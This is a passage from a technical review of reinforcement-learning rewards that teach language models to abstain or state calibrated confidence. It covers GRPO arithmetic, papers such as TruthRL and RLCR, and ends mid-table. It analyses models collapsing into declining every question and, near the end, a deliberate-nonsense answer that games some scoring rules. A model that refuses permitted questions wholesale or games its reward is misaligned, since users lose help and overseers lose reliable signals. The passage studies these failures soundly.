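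Telling a model about a penalty does not reliably replace training with one. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested 11 leading models of the time on school maths, medical and science questions, telling them that a wrong answer would lose between 1 and 100 points. The models typically declined fewer than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong, although a penalty of 100 makes an answer worthwhile only above 99% confidence. GPT-5 mini responded much more strongly to stated penalties in tests by Zong and colleagues, but those tests used more obscure questions and a prompt that also rewarded declining.

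### The penalty in one group of eight answers

Most of the proposed remedies train with the payoffs from Chow's rule, which are 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. Suppose a model answers one question eight times, with two right answers, two abstentions and four wrong answers. With λ = 1, the rewards add up to −2, so their mean is −0.25, and their standard deviation is 0.83. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives these advantages:

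| Reward scheme | Each right answer | Each abstention | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| λ = 1 | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| λ = 3 | +1.26 | +0.70 | −0.98 |

Without a penalty, training discourages abstentions exactly as much as wrong answers. With one, it encourages abstaining on this question. An abstention has a positive advantage whenever the group's mean reward is below 0, which happens when

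right answers / (right + wrong answers) < λ / (1 + λ)

Here a third of the answers are right, which is below the 0.50 threshold for λ = 1. If four of the six answers had been right, the mean would be +0.25 and training would discourage abstaining. GRPO therefore applies Chow's rule to the model's success rate on the question, without requiring the model to state a probability. But if all eight attempts are answers, training has no abstention to reinforce.

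### A penalty of 1

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used λ = 1. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG, NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The models answered both with and without retrieved passages, and a larger Llama model judged the answers. For comparison, the researchers also trained with only two rewards, +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The table gives the average percentages of right and wrong answers over the four test sets.

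| Model | Before training: right / wrong | Two outcomes: right / wrong | Three outcomes: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with passages | 37.7 / 54.1 | 52.2 / 47.7 | 44.4 / 18.8 |
| Llama, from memory | 32.1 / 53.1 | 36.7 / 63.3 | 31.0 / 20.5 |
| Qwen, with passages | 38.6 / 46.5 | 47.9 / 50.1 | 37.6 / 14.6 |
| Qwen, from memory | 22.7 / 61.4 | 28.6 / 70.6 | 18.6 / 12.9 |

Two-outcome training gave the most right answers and almost eliminated abstention. The three-outcome reward led to 29 to 58 percentage points fewer wrong answers than two-outcome training, but also 6 to 10 points fewer right answers. In all four rows, the three-outcome model scores higher than the two-outcome model for any λ above about 0.3.

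The abstentions were fairly appropriate. On CRAG questions that almost no training method got right, the three-outcome Llama model declined to answer 84.5% and got the rest wrong, while the two-outcome model got nearly all of them wrong.

Wei and colleagues also tried giving "I don't know" a full point on questions beyond the model's knowledge, defined as those it never answered correctly in 256 attempts. For the Llama model with passages, wrong answers stayed at about 19%, and right answers fell from 44.4% to 42.1%. Identifying these questions in advance may have added little because each GRPO group already gives a rough measure of the model's success rate.

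The choice of grader had a much larger effect. When a program accepted only exact matches with the reference answer, it marked many right answers as wrong, and the model learned to decline about 96% of CRAG questions. Claim verification avoids this problem, since a program can match a verdict of *supported*, *refuted* or NEI exactly, but mistaken labels could have the same effect.

### Varying the penalty

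Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate model for each penalty, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They began with logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty, a small Qwen model answered every puzzle and got 84% right. With a penalty of λ = 1, it declined about 60% of the harder puzzles and 10% of the easier ones, and about 95% of its answers were right. With λ = 10, more than 99% of its answers were right, but with λ = 20 the model declined every puzzle.

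They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Training penalty | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none |
| λ = 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% |
| λ = 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

The first step lowers wrong answers by five points and right answers by only one. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 removes another 3.5 points of wrong answers but 25 points of right ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least seven times as much harm as a right answer does good. When Mohamadi and colleagues scored all five of their MATH models at each of the five penalties, the model trained with the matching penalty came first at three of them.

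The models can also work in sequence. The λ = 10 model tries each problem first, and whenever a model declines, the problem goes to the one trained with the next lower penalty. On MATH, the sequence got 90.0% of problems right and 10.0% wrong, with an average of 1.58 queries per problem. The wrong answers occur because the last model almost always answers. A fact-checking service could end the sequence with a person instead.

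In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) kept the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 and varied the reward for "I don't know". If abstaining earns r, the model does best to answer only when its probability of being right is above (r + 1)/2. They trained IBM's 2-billion-parameter Granite model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams.

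| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: right / wrong / declined | Qwen: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49 / 51 / 0% | 61 / 39 / 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46 / 46 / 7% | 60 / 33 / 7% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 15 / 6 / 78% | 56 / 27 / 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100% | 48 / 10 / 41% |

The same reward had very different effects on the two models. Before training, Granite got 47% of the questions right and Qwen 68%, so a threshold of 0.50 was slightly above Granite's average chance of being right and well below Qwen's. A developer therefore can't copy a penalty from one model to another and expect the same abstention rate. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of less than about ten points mean little, but Granite's jump from 7% to 78% is far larger.

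On open-ended maths problems, Granite almost never answered "I don't know" before training, so GRPO had almost no abstentions to reinforce. After training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, it got 66% right and 34% wrong, and never abstained. Jha and colleagues then added a fine-tuning stage before GRPO, using examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. With a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, this version abstained on 39% of the problems and got 35% right and 26% wrong. Right answers fell by 31 percentage points and wrong answers by 8, so this version did worse overall unless λ is at least nearly 4.

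### One model for every target

A service that covers both celebrity gossip and medicine would need several such models, or one that follows a target stated in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues proposed. Mohamadi and colleagues tried the second option on MATH by training one model with varying penalties and stating the penalty in each prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points over the range of penalties, compared with 34 for the separate models. An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, produced almost no response to the target.

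*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the problem to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In the paper's method, RLEC, the prompt gives a confidence target p, and the penalty for a wrong answer starts from p/(1 − p).

| Target | Penalty | With division: abstention / wrong answer | Without division: abstention / wrong answer |
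|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.77 / −1.29 | +0.38 / −0.63 |
| 0.9 | 9 | +0.77 / −1.29 | +3.38 / −5.63 |

A penalty nine times as large makes the standard deviation nine times as large, so dividing by it cancels the difference between the targets. This happens in every group with only two kinds of outcome. The earlier group of eight kept some of the difference because it contained right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, but such groups were rare in training and became rarer.

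RLEC subtracts the mean and leaves out the division. High targets then produce such large penalties that they can dominate training, so He and colleagues multiply all the rewards for a target p by (1 − p)^b and raise b gradually from 0 to 1. At b = 1, a right answer earns 1 − p and a wrong one loses p. An answer with probability q of being right then has an expected reward of

q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p = q − p

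This is above 0 exactly when q is above p, so the scaling does not change when the model should answer.

He and colleagues trained Qwen models with 4 and 30 billion parameters on maths problems and HotpotQA, then tested them on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. When the researchers put the division back, the model's abstention rates were again nearly the same across targets. On competition maths, abstention rose steadily as the target increased in steps of 0.01.

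An accuracy of 81% falls short of a 90% target, and obscure facts were much harder. On SimpleQA Verified, the 30B model answered only 8% of questions correctly when it had to answer all of them, and its accuracy fell short of the ten targets by an average of 37 points. It evidently could not separate the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong. He et al. ran each training setting only once.

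The division may not fully explain the earlier failures, because Mohamadi and colleagues trained their puzzle models with a variant of GRPO that omits it. If they used the same variant on MATH, the weak response there must have another cause. One possible cause is the size of the rewards, since RLEC also failed to distinguish targets when b stayed at 1 throughout training.

### Missing knowledge and missing evidence

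A model may have to say "I don't know" because it lacks knowledge or because the input lacks evidence. If someone asks which country Acme's founder was born in and supplies no passages, some models may be able to answer and others may not. If the models must answer only from passages that say she was born in Alder but not where Alder is, none of them can derive the country.

This affects how a developer can set the reward. Whether a model knows something varies between models and changes during training, so most developers give "I don't know" the same reward on every question. Missing evidence is a property of the input, so annotators can label it in advance, and an abstention can then be right or wrong. NEI works the same way. The experiments differ in what their training questions lacked:

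| Experiment | What was missing in training |
|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Information in the problem |
| Tsvilodub and colleagues | Mostly information in the question, with some unknown answers and false premises |
| Wei and colleagues, from memory | Knowledge in the model |
| Wei and colleagues, with passages | Knowledge or evidence, without distinguishing them |
| Mohamadi and colleagues | The ability to solve a solvable problem |
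| Jha and colleagues | Medical knowledge, or the ability to solve a problem |
| He and colleagues (RLEC) | The ability to solve a problem, and on HotpotQA sometimes evidence |

RLEC includes some training on missing evidence, since its version of HotpotQA leaves out one or both of the needed paragraphs in some examples. But the reward depends only on whether the answer matches the reference, so a model that has memorized the answer earns full reward without the paragraphs. TruthRL's reward also does not depend on whether the passages support the answer. A fact-checker trained this way could learn to give a definite verdict from memory when the right verdict on the evidence packet is NEI.

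Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, came closer to training for insufficient evidence by also rewarding the model for naming what is missing. They first had a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters imitate 4,600 worked examples written by the larger model DeepSeek-V3. They then applied GRPO to the maths problems from Shi and colleagues, about 30% of them unanswerable, with these rewards:

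| Response | Answerable problem | Unanswerable problem |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | not possible |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the gap correctly named | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", with the gap missing or wrong | −1 | 0.3 |

A small language model decides whether the named gap matches a reference. Every correctly formatted response also earns 1 point. Wrong answers carry no penalty here. The −1 penalizes needless abstention, as μ does for an unwarranted "not enough information" (NEI) verdict.

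The reward for naming the gap also changes when the model should decline. Let n be the probability that the problem is unanswerable, a the chance of a right answer if it is answerable, and g the reward for declining an unanswerable problem. Declining has the higher expected reward when

n > (1 + a) / (1 + a + g)

With a = 0.6, a model that can say what information is missing (g = 1) should decline when n is above 0.62, while one that can't (g = 0.3) should decline only when n is above 0.84. An "I don't know" without an explanation is therefore seldom a good guess.

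Liang and colleagues tested several versions on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions.

| Version | Answerable: right | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined and gap named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Imitation only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Full method | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| No reward for naming the gap | 55.9% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% |
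| No penalty for needless abstention | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| No unanswerable examples | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |

The model learned to identify missing information mostly by imitation, and the special reward added only about 5 points. The penalty for needless abstention had a larger effect. Without it, the model declined to answer 36% of the answerable questions. Learning to abstain also lowered accuracy on answerable questions, which was 10 points higher in the version trained without unanswerable examples.

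A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, did about as well without extra training. With five examples in its prompt, it declined 66.2% of the unanswerable questions, identified what information was missing on 60.1%, and got 70.8% of the answerable ones right. The method therefore looks most useful for developers who need a small model.

For the claim that Acme's founder was born in France, a similar reward would give a verifier 0.3 for answering NEI and another 0.7 for adding that the packet lacks information on which country Alder is in. Each training example would need a reference description of the missing information. The deletion method that Atanasova and colleagues used could supply many of these descriptions, because the deleted text is often exactly the missing information.

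## Why penalised models can learn to decline everything

Some of the models in the last section stopped answering altogether. The puzzle model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained with a penalty of 20 could probably have earned points by answering. At that penalty, answering earns points on average if the model is right more than 95% of the time, and the version trained with a penalty of 10 was right more often than that. In August 2026, Che and colleagues published an analysis of how this can happen.

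A model that rarely answers rarely gets feedback on whether its answers are right. Developers usually limit harmful drift with an *anchor*, a separate penalty that grows as the trained model's behaviour departs from the original model's. But as answers become rare, the anchor's effect on the decision whether to answer weakens along with the reward signal, so neither gets the model answering again in any reasonable time.

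### How the reward and the anchor fade together

Let the model answer a question with probability σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). Training adjusts v, which is 0 when the model answers half the time and strongly negative when it almost never answers. If q is the chance that an answer would be right, answering has an expected score of m = (1 + λ)q − λ, as in Chow's rule. The expected reward is σ(v) × m, and training moves v in proportion to the slope of that reward:

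σ′(v) × m, where σ′(v) = σ(v)(1 − σ(v))

The usual anchor is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. If the original model had the value v₀, the anchor also has a slope containing σ′(v), and the two add up to

σ′(v) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

The table gives both parts for a question that the model would get right 95% of the time, with λ = 4.5, β = 0.001 and an original answer rate of 88%. Both parts push the model towards answering.

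| Answer rate | σ′(v) | Push from the reward | Pull from the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0.106 | 0.077 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.181 | 0.0005 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0072 | 0.00007 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.00007 | 0.000001 |

The KL penalty that anchors the model to its original behaviour also does little to stop it from declining everything. For a model that originally answered 88% of the time, declining everything gives a KL divergence of only 2.1, which lowers the reward by between 0.002 and 0.11 points at typical values of β. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction would make this penalty infinite, but standard training does not do this.

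### What else a collapse needs

Fading alone does not cause a collapse. If every question had its own v, the bracket above would settle at v = v₀ + m/β. With a weak anchor, the model would then answer the questions where m is positive and decline the rest, as it should. Che and colleagues prove that a collapse in their model of training needs three conditions at once:

- Answering everything loses reward on average, which means that the average q is below λ/(1 + λ).
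- The decisions on all questions pass through one shared, bounded readout.
- Abstaining is an action that the model takes during training.

In the mathematical model, the shared readout is v = c₀ + c₄φ, where φ is a signal between 0 and 1 that depends on the question, and c₀ and c₄ are the same for all questions. Suppose four fifths of the questions are hard, with a 25% chance of a right answer, and one fifth are easy, with a 95% chance. When the penalty for a wrong answer is λ = 4.5, answering the hard questions loses 2.5 points and answering the easy ones gains 0.145, both averaged over the whole set. The hard questions therefore dominate the update to c₀ and lower it, which also reduces the answer rate on the easy questions.

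| Policy | Questions answered | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | −2.36 |
| Answer each question one time in ten | 10% | −0.24 |
| Answer each question one time in a hundred | 1% | −0.02 |
| Answer nothing | 0% | 0 |
| Answer only the easy fifth | 20% | +0.15 |

The model can achieve 94% of the possible improvement by declining everything, which only requires lowering c₀. To answer only the easy questions, it must also make c₄ large enough to separate them from the hard ones. But c₄ grows only with the logarithm of training time, so the training time needed grows exponentially with the separation required.

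The table also explains why the training curve looks like progress. Average reward climbs from −2.36 towards 0 while coverage disappears. When answers are rare, σ′(v) is nearly equal to σ(v), so the answer rate shrinks at a speed proportional to its own square, which makes it fall roughly as 1/t in training time t. The remaining loss L (the average reward with its sign reversed) obeys

c₁ / (t log² t) ≤ L ≤ c₂ / t

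for constants c₁ and c₂, over most of the period before the model begins to recover. Doubling the training time therefore roughly halves the remaining loss, as in many healthy runs. A developer who logs only the reward would miss the problem, while one who also logs coverage on questions the model is known to answer well would see it at once.

A model that answers every question often loses reward. Che and colleagues cite AA-Omniscience, a hard factual benchmark with λ = 1. When it launched in 2025, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero. The others were wrong on at least half of the questions they answered, and they would presumably have done no better on the ones they declined.

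### How GRPO erases the penalty

The analysis so far assumes that the size of each reward affects the model's update. GRPO can remove this effect when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as He and colleagues found with confidence targets. For example, a group of eight responses might contain seven abstentions and one wrong answer.

| | λ = 1 | λ = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | −0.125 | −0.5625 |
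| Standard deviation | 0.331 | 1.488 |
| Advantage of the wrong answer | −2.65 | −2.65 |
| Advantage of each abstention | +0.38 | +0.38 |

The wrong answer's advantage is −√7 for every λ, and a lone right answer would get +√7. If the answer is right with probability q, its expected advantage is

q√7 − (1 − q)√7 = (2q − 1)√7

The lone answer's expected advantage is positive whenever q is above 1/2, so the threshold the model learns from such groups is 0.50, whatever the penalty. At λ = 4.5, Chow's rule favours abstaining when q is below 0.82. A question with q = 0.70 has an expected score of −0.65, but the lone answer's expected advantage is +1.06. When q is between 0.50 and 0.82, GRPO therefore trains the model to give answers that the penalty was meant to prevent.

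In groups with many answers, the size of the penalty matters again and pushes the answer rate down. For questions in the contested range, the two effects balance at an intermediate answer rate that depends on the group size. With groups of eight, q = 0.70 and λ = 4.5, that rate is about 70%, although the rule favours never answering at these values. This calculation gives each question its own v. With a shared readout, the hard questions can still lower the answer rate on the contested ones.

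Without the division by the standard deviation, the threshold stays where Chow's rule puts it, but the collapse remains possible.

### Collapse in two language models

Che and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mix of trivia questions much like the one above. The model got four fifths of the questions right 15% to 35% of the time, and the rest at least 90% of the time. It had to start each response with one of two symbols, for answering or refusing, so the researchers could read the probability of answering exactly. Their training method does not divide by the standard deviation, so the GRPO effect could not be the cause of a collapse.

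They then tracked how likely the model was to answer 500 easy questions that were not in the training set. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard training questions and kept everything else the same, including the anchor. The table gives the median probability of answering the easy questions.

| | Start | Step 10 | Step 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, penalty on all questions (three runs) | 1.000 | 0.008 or less | 0.00002 or less |
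| 1.5B, control (three runs) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 7B, penalty on all questions (one run) | 0.56 | near 0 | 1.0 |
| 7B, control (one run) | 0.56 | 0.93 | 1.0 |

When forced to answer the easy questions, the 1.5B model was still right on 94% to 97% of attempts at every check, so it had not lost the ability to answer them. The control shows that the hard questions caused the model to decline the easy ones. At the end of training, the reward gradient on a fixed test batch was 0 and the anchor's gradient was below 0.000000001, while the control's reward gradient was 108.

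The 7B model's answer probability stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps and then recovered, so a developer who stopped at step 5,000 would have released a model that answered almost nothing. The median returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so the model must still have been declining many of the easy questions. The theory predicts a late recovery, but one run is little evidence of when to expect it.

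These experiments show convincingly that the collapse can happen, but their set-up favoured it. The researchers chose a mix of questions in which answering everything would lose heavily, and the forced choice between two symbols put every decision at the same place in the output. Both models also come from the same family.

### How far the proof covers ordinary models

The full proof assumes that the choice to answer and the content of the answer depend on separate parameters. An ordinary transformer uses the same parameters for both and has no single number like c₀ that raises or lowers every answer rate. Che and colleagues say their theorem does not cover such a model, or common features of real training software such as limits on the size of each update. The proof also requires a bounded readout, and a model with an unbounded one can escape much sooner. Their experiments show a collapse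 in ordinary transformers, but only with the forced first symbol.

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, November 2026) provides evidence on two of these gaps. In the study, a 1.5B Qwen model solving school maths problems could give "I don't know" as its final answer, with or without working first. The model initially got 70.1% of answers right, so answering everything breaks even at a penalty of 0.701/0.299 = 2.34 per wrong answer. Bottman and Oblomkov trained it for 100 steps at penalties above and below this value.

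| Penalty | Runs | Held-out problems declined |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 2% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.9 | 1 | 3% |
| 2.9 | 1 | 6% |
| 9.4 | 2 | 99% or more |

At the highest penalty, the model declined even the problems it had solved in eight tries out of eight, so a forced first symbol is not necessary for a collapse. At a penalty of 2.9, answering everything initially lost reward, but the model's accuracy when answering rose past the new threshold of 75% within 40 steps, and it kept answering. At 9.4, accuracy reached 77% to 80%, well short of the required 90%, before the model stopped answering. A penalty slightly too high for the original model can therefore be safe if the model improves quickly enough.

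Bottman and Oblomkov also measured how much training on one kind of input changes verdicts on another, using two models that judged whether short programs were correct or buggy. An update on correct programs moved the verdict on buggy ones almost as far as an update on buggy programs did (0.89 times as far in one model and 0.99 times in the other). When they trained one of the models only on buggy programs, it went from recognising 80% of correct programs to calling all of them buggy within 30 steps. They had first fine-tuned both models to state the verdict at the start of each reply, so in models that reason first, training on one kind of program may affect verdicts on the other less.

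### Why three-outcome rewards have often worked

In TruthRL, Wei and colleagues trained models with a three-outcome reward, and the models kept answering. Che and colleagues say this doesn't contradict the theory, because TruthRL already uses λ = 1, so replacing the designed penalty with a penalty of 1 changes nothing. They add that answering everything may not have lost reward on TruthRL's training data, since retrieved passages make questions easier. They also warn that a rising average reward would not count against the theory, because average reward also rises in a collapsing run.

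The argument about easier questions works better for the models with passages than for those answering from memory. The Llama model trained to answer everything from memory was right on 37% of the test questions, which loses reward at λ = 1. Yet after three-outcome training, the memory-only Llama still answered about half of the questions. These figures come from testing, not training, but they suggest that an ordinary model can avoid collapse even when answering everything loses reward. It probably separates known from unknown questions better than a four-parameter readout can, and it has more time to learn to do so with a penalty of 1 than with a penalty of 4.5.

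Other researchers have run into this problem by accident. *KARL* (2026) calls it the "abstention trap" and reports that models trained with abstention rewards often end up declining every question. Jha and colleagues saw it on competition maths with the small Granite model, which they had first fine-tuned to say "I don't know" on problems it had got wrong. With a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, this version declined 81% of the problems and got 9% right and 10% wrong, for an average reward of −0.22. The original model answered nearly everything, got 46% right, and would have averaged −0.08 under the same rule.

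The main cause in that case was probably the fine-tuning, not the penalty. About 60% of the fine-tuning answers were "I don't know", and even the version that later had the least reason to abstain got only 25% of the problems right. A model that weak earns more reward by declining than by answering everything. Teaching a model to abstain by imitation can therefore make it decline everything, because the training damages its ability to answer.

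### Remedies that keep abstention as an action

The simplest precaution is to measure the model's accuracy p on the training questions and keep λ below p/(1 − p), so that answering everything does not lose reward on average. A developer who needs a stricter model could start there and raise the penalty as accuracy improves. Bottman and Oblomkov tested a similar schedule on logic problems, where the safe option was an unproved claim instead of "I don't know". Three runs that began with generous rewards for proper attempts and then moved to a harsh reward scheme stayed at least 67% honest. Runs that used the harsh scheme from the start fell to between 4% and 15% honest, then partly recovered.

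Several proposals change what an abstention earns on each question:

- In *TIAR* (2026), the reward falls from +1 when every sampled answer in the group is wrong to −1 when every one is right.
- *REIN* (2026) encourages abstention when the group contains no correct answer.
- *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), on models that search for information, starts from 1 minus the model's estimated chance of success and lowers the reward if the model is declining too often across the whole batch.

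The TIAR reward crosses 0 at a success rate of one half, which is also the rate above which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining at λ = 1. It therefore strengthens the signal without moving the threshold. TIAR and REIN both use sampled answers to judge whether the model can handle the question, so neither can do this when every sample is an abstention. The batch-wide adjustment avoids this weakness because it responds to the overall rate of declining, though it can act only through groups that still contain an answer.

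Discarding groups in which every response earns the same reward, and sampling again until the batch is full, does not help by itself. Che and colleagues prove that this leaves the reward's expected contribution to the gradient unchanged per sampled response, because the discarded groups contributed nothing and the remaining groups still move the model in the same direction.

Choosing the questions before training, by contrast, changes the mix of questions. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes doing this for a 501-billion-parameter open-weights model. Right answers earned a reward of 1, abstentions 0.5 and wrong answers 0, which gives the same threshold as λ = 1. The developers sampled 16 responses to each candidate question, dropped the questions where all 16 earned the same reward, sorted the rest into five bands by average reward and drew equally from each band.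 If the bands divide the range evenly, the average response earns about 0.5, the same as an abstention, so there is little overall pressure to abstain. Confident errors fell during training, while accuracy on questions the model already knew stayed roughly stable. The selected questions made up only about 3% of the reinforcement learning tasks, so the rest of the training may also have helped to keep the model answering.

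He and colleagues vary the target between examples, which may also protect against collapse. A tenth of their training prompts had a target of 0, at which any answer is worth giving, and the average target was about 0.4. Under their final reward scale, a model that is right on more than 40% of questions gains on average by answering everything.

### Collapse into NEI

A verifier can collapse in the same way if a wrong NEI is not penalised (μ = 0), but it is less likely to if a wrong NEI is penalised as much as a wrong definite verdict. Suppose a third of the training claims are unresolved and the verifier gives the right definite verdict on 80% of the others. If it never answers NEI, it is right on 53% of all claims and wrong on 47%.

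| Penalties | Never answer NEI | Always answer NEI |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, μ = 0 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| λ = 1, μ = 1 | 0.07 | −0.33 |
| λ = 3, μ = 0 | −0.87 | 0.33 |
| λ = 3, μ = 3 | −0.87 | −1.67 |

With μ = 0, the verifier improves its score by moving all its verdicts towards NEI, much as the trivia model did by declining everything. At λ = 3, always answering NEI scores worse than never answering it only if μ is above 1.8.

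## Rewards that score stated confidence

Che and colleagues propose preventing the collapse they analysed, in which a model learns to abstain on everything, by removing the option to abstain during training. The model answers every question and states a confidence c, and the reward depends on both. Every training question therefore produces feedback on an answer. When the system is in use, a program withholds answers whose confidence is below a threshold. The operator can move this threshold to change the penalty for wrong answers without retraining the model.

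This works only if the stated confidence is accurate. The reward therefore has to be higher for accurate confidence than for overstated or understated confidence, and it must not make the answers worse.

### Subtracting the Brier score

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a reward called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). It gives the usual point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence:

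- right answer: 1 − (1 − c)²
- wrong answer: −c²

At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 0.5, a right answer earns 0.75 and a wrong one loses 0.25. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p)c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)²

In the last form, any gap between c and p lowers the average reward by the square of the gap, so the best confidence is c = p, which gives an average reward of p². Because p² rises with p, the model also has an incentive to choose the answer most likely to be right.

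The earlier verifier assigns probabilities of 0.55 to *supported*, 0.40 to NEI and 0.05 to *refuted*. If these are accurate, answering *supported* with a confidence of 0.55 earns an average reward of 0.30, and answering NEI with a confidence of 0.40 earns 0.16. Stating a confidence of 0.9 for *supported* would lower its average reward to 0.18. The most probable verdict earns the highest average reward when confidence is stated accurately, as it also does under equal penalties (λ = μ).

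In GRPO, the signal comes from comparing sampled responses. Suppose a model is right half the time on a question and produces these four responses:

| Response | Reward | Reward minus the group's mean |
|---|---|---|
| Right, confidence 0.9 | 0.99 | +0.825 |
| Right, confidence 0.6 | 0.84 | +0.675 |
| Wrong, confidence 0.9 | −0.81 | −0.975 |
| Wrong, confidence 0.6 | −0.36 | −0.525 |

The advantages of the two responses at 0.9 add up to −0.15 and those of the two at 0.6 to +0.15, so training moves the model towards 0.6. (Damani and colleagues leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.) If every response had stated 0.95, the group would contain no information about whether 0.6 would have earned more. According to *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), this is because the model samples the number as text, so the calibration signal can reach the model only as a reward. The confidences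 that uncalibrated models state cluster on a few values (*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, 2026), so this limitation could slow the start of training.

### Accuracy and calibration after RLCR

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third with one and a third with neither. The model reasoned, answered, analyzed what might be wrong, and then stated its confidence. For comparison, they trained the same model with a right-or-wrong reward, and trained a second model of the same size to estimate how likely that model's answers were to be right.

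| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Six other test sets: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, second model for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

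After training that scored answers only as right or wrong, the model stated nearly 100% confidence in almost every answer, so its calibration error was the same as its error rate. RLCR removed most of this overconfidence with almost no loss of accuracy.

A calibration error of 0.03 doesn't show that a model is more confident in its right answers than its wrong ones, since a model that stated 0.62 for every HotpotQA answer would have an error near 0. That model's Brier score would be 0.235. RLCR's is 0.21, compared with 0.37 after right-or-wrong training, so most of the improvement came from getting the average confidence right and a smaller part from separating right answers from wrong ones. The HotpotQA test questions in the table came with both needed paragraphs, so these scores don't show whether confidence falls when evidence is missing.

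On the six other test sets, which cover trivia, science, common sense and maths, the calibration error was 0.21. This is less than half the error after right-or-wrong training, but still large. When the researchers sampled several answers to one question from these sets, the confidences in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 1. A verifier with the same fault might output a confidence of 0.8 for *supported* in one run and 0.7 for NEI in the next.

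The reward mattered more than the written analysis. Prompting the right-or-wrong model to analyse its doubts lowered its HotpotQA calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis. Damani and colleagues also trained a model with 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, which is equivalent to λ = 1. When they told this model to answer every question and state its confidence, its calibration error was 0.31. An abstention reward trains a model only to judge whether its confidence in an answer is above or below one threshold.

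The gains varied with the model and the subject. On HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B had a calibration error of 0.09 after RLCR and 0.38 after right-or-wrong training. For Qwen3-8B, the gap was smaller, with 0.23 after RLCR and 0.36 after right-or-wrong training. On maths, RLCR and the second-model approach both had an error of 0.10, but the second model ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67. Adding a short stage of imitation before RLCR raised its AUROC to 0.78 but cut accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

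### When a wrong answer on purpose earns more

A model can make its chance of being right almost exactly 0 by writing nonsense. If it also states a confidence of 0, it is perfectly calibrated. Under RLCR this earns 0, and any honest attempt earns p², so the trick never pays. Other weightings of the same two terms do not have this property. With the Brier score alone, an honest attempt earns

−p(1 − p)² − (1 − p)p² = −p(1 − p)

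With the point for a right answer and the Brier score counted twice, it earns

p − 2p(1 − p) = 2p² − p

| Chance of being right | RLCR | Brier score alone | Brier score doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.21 | −0.12 |
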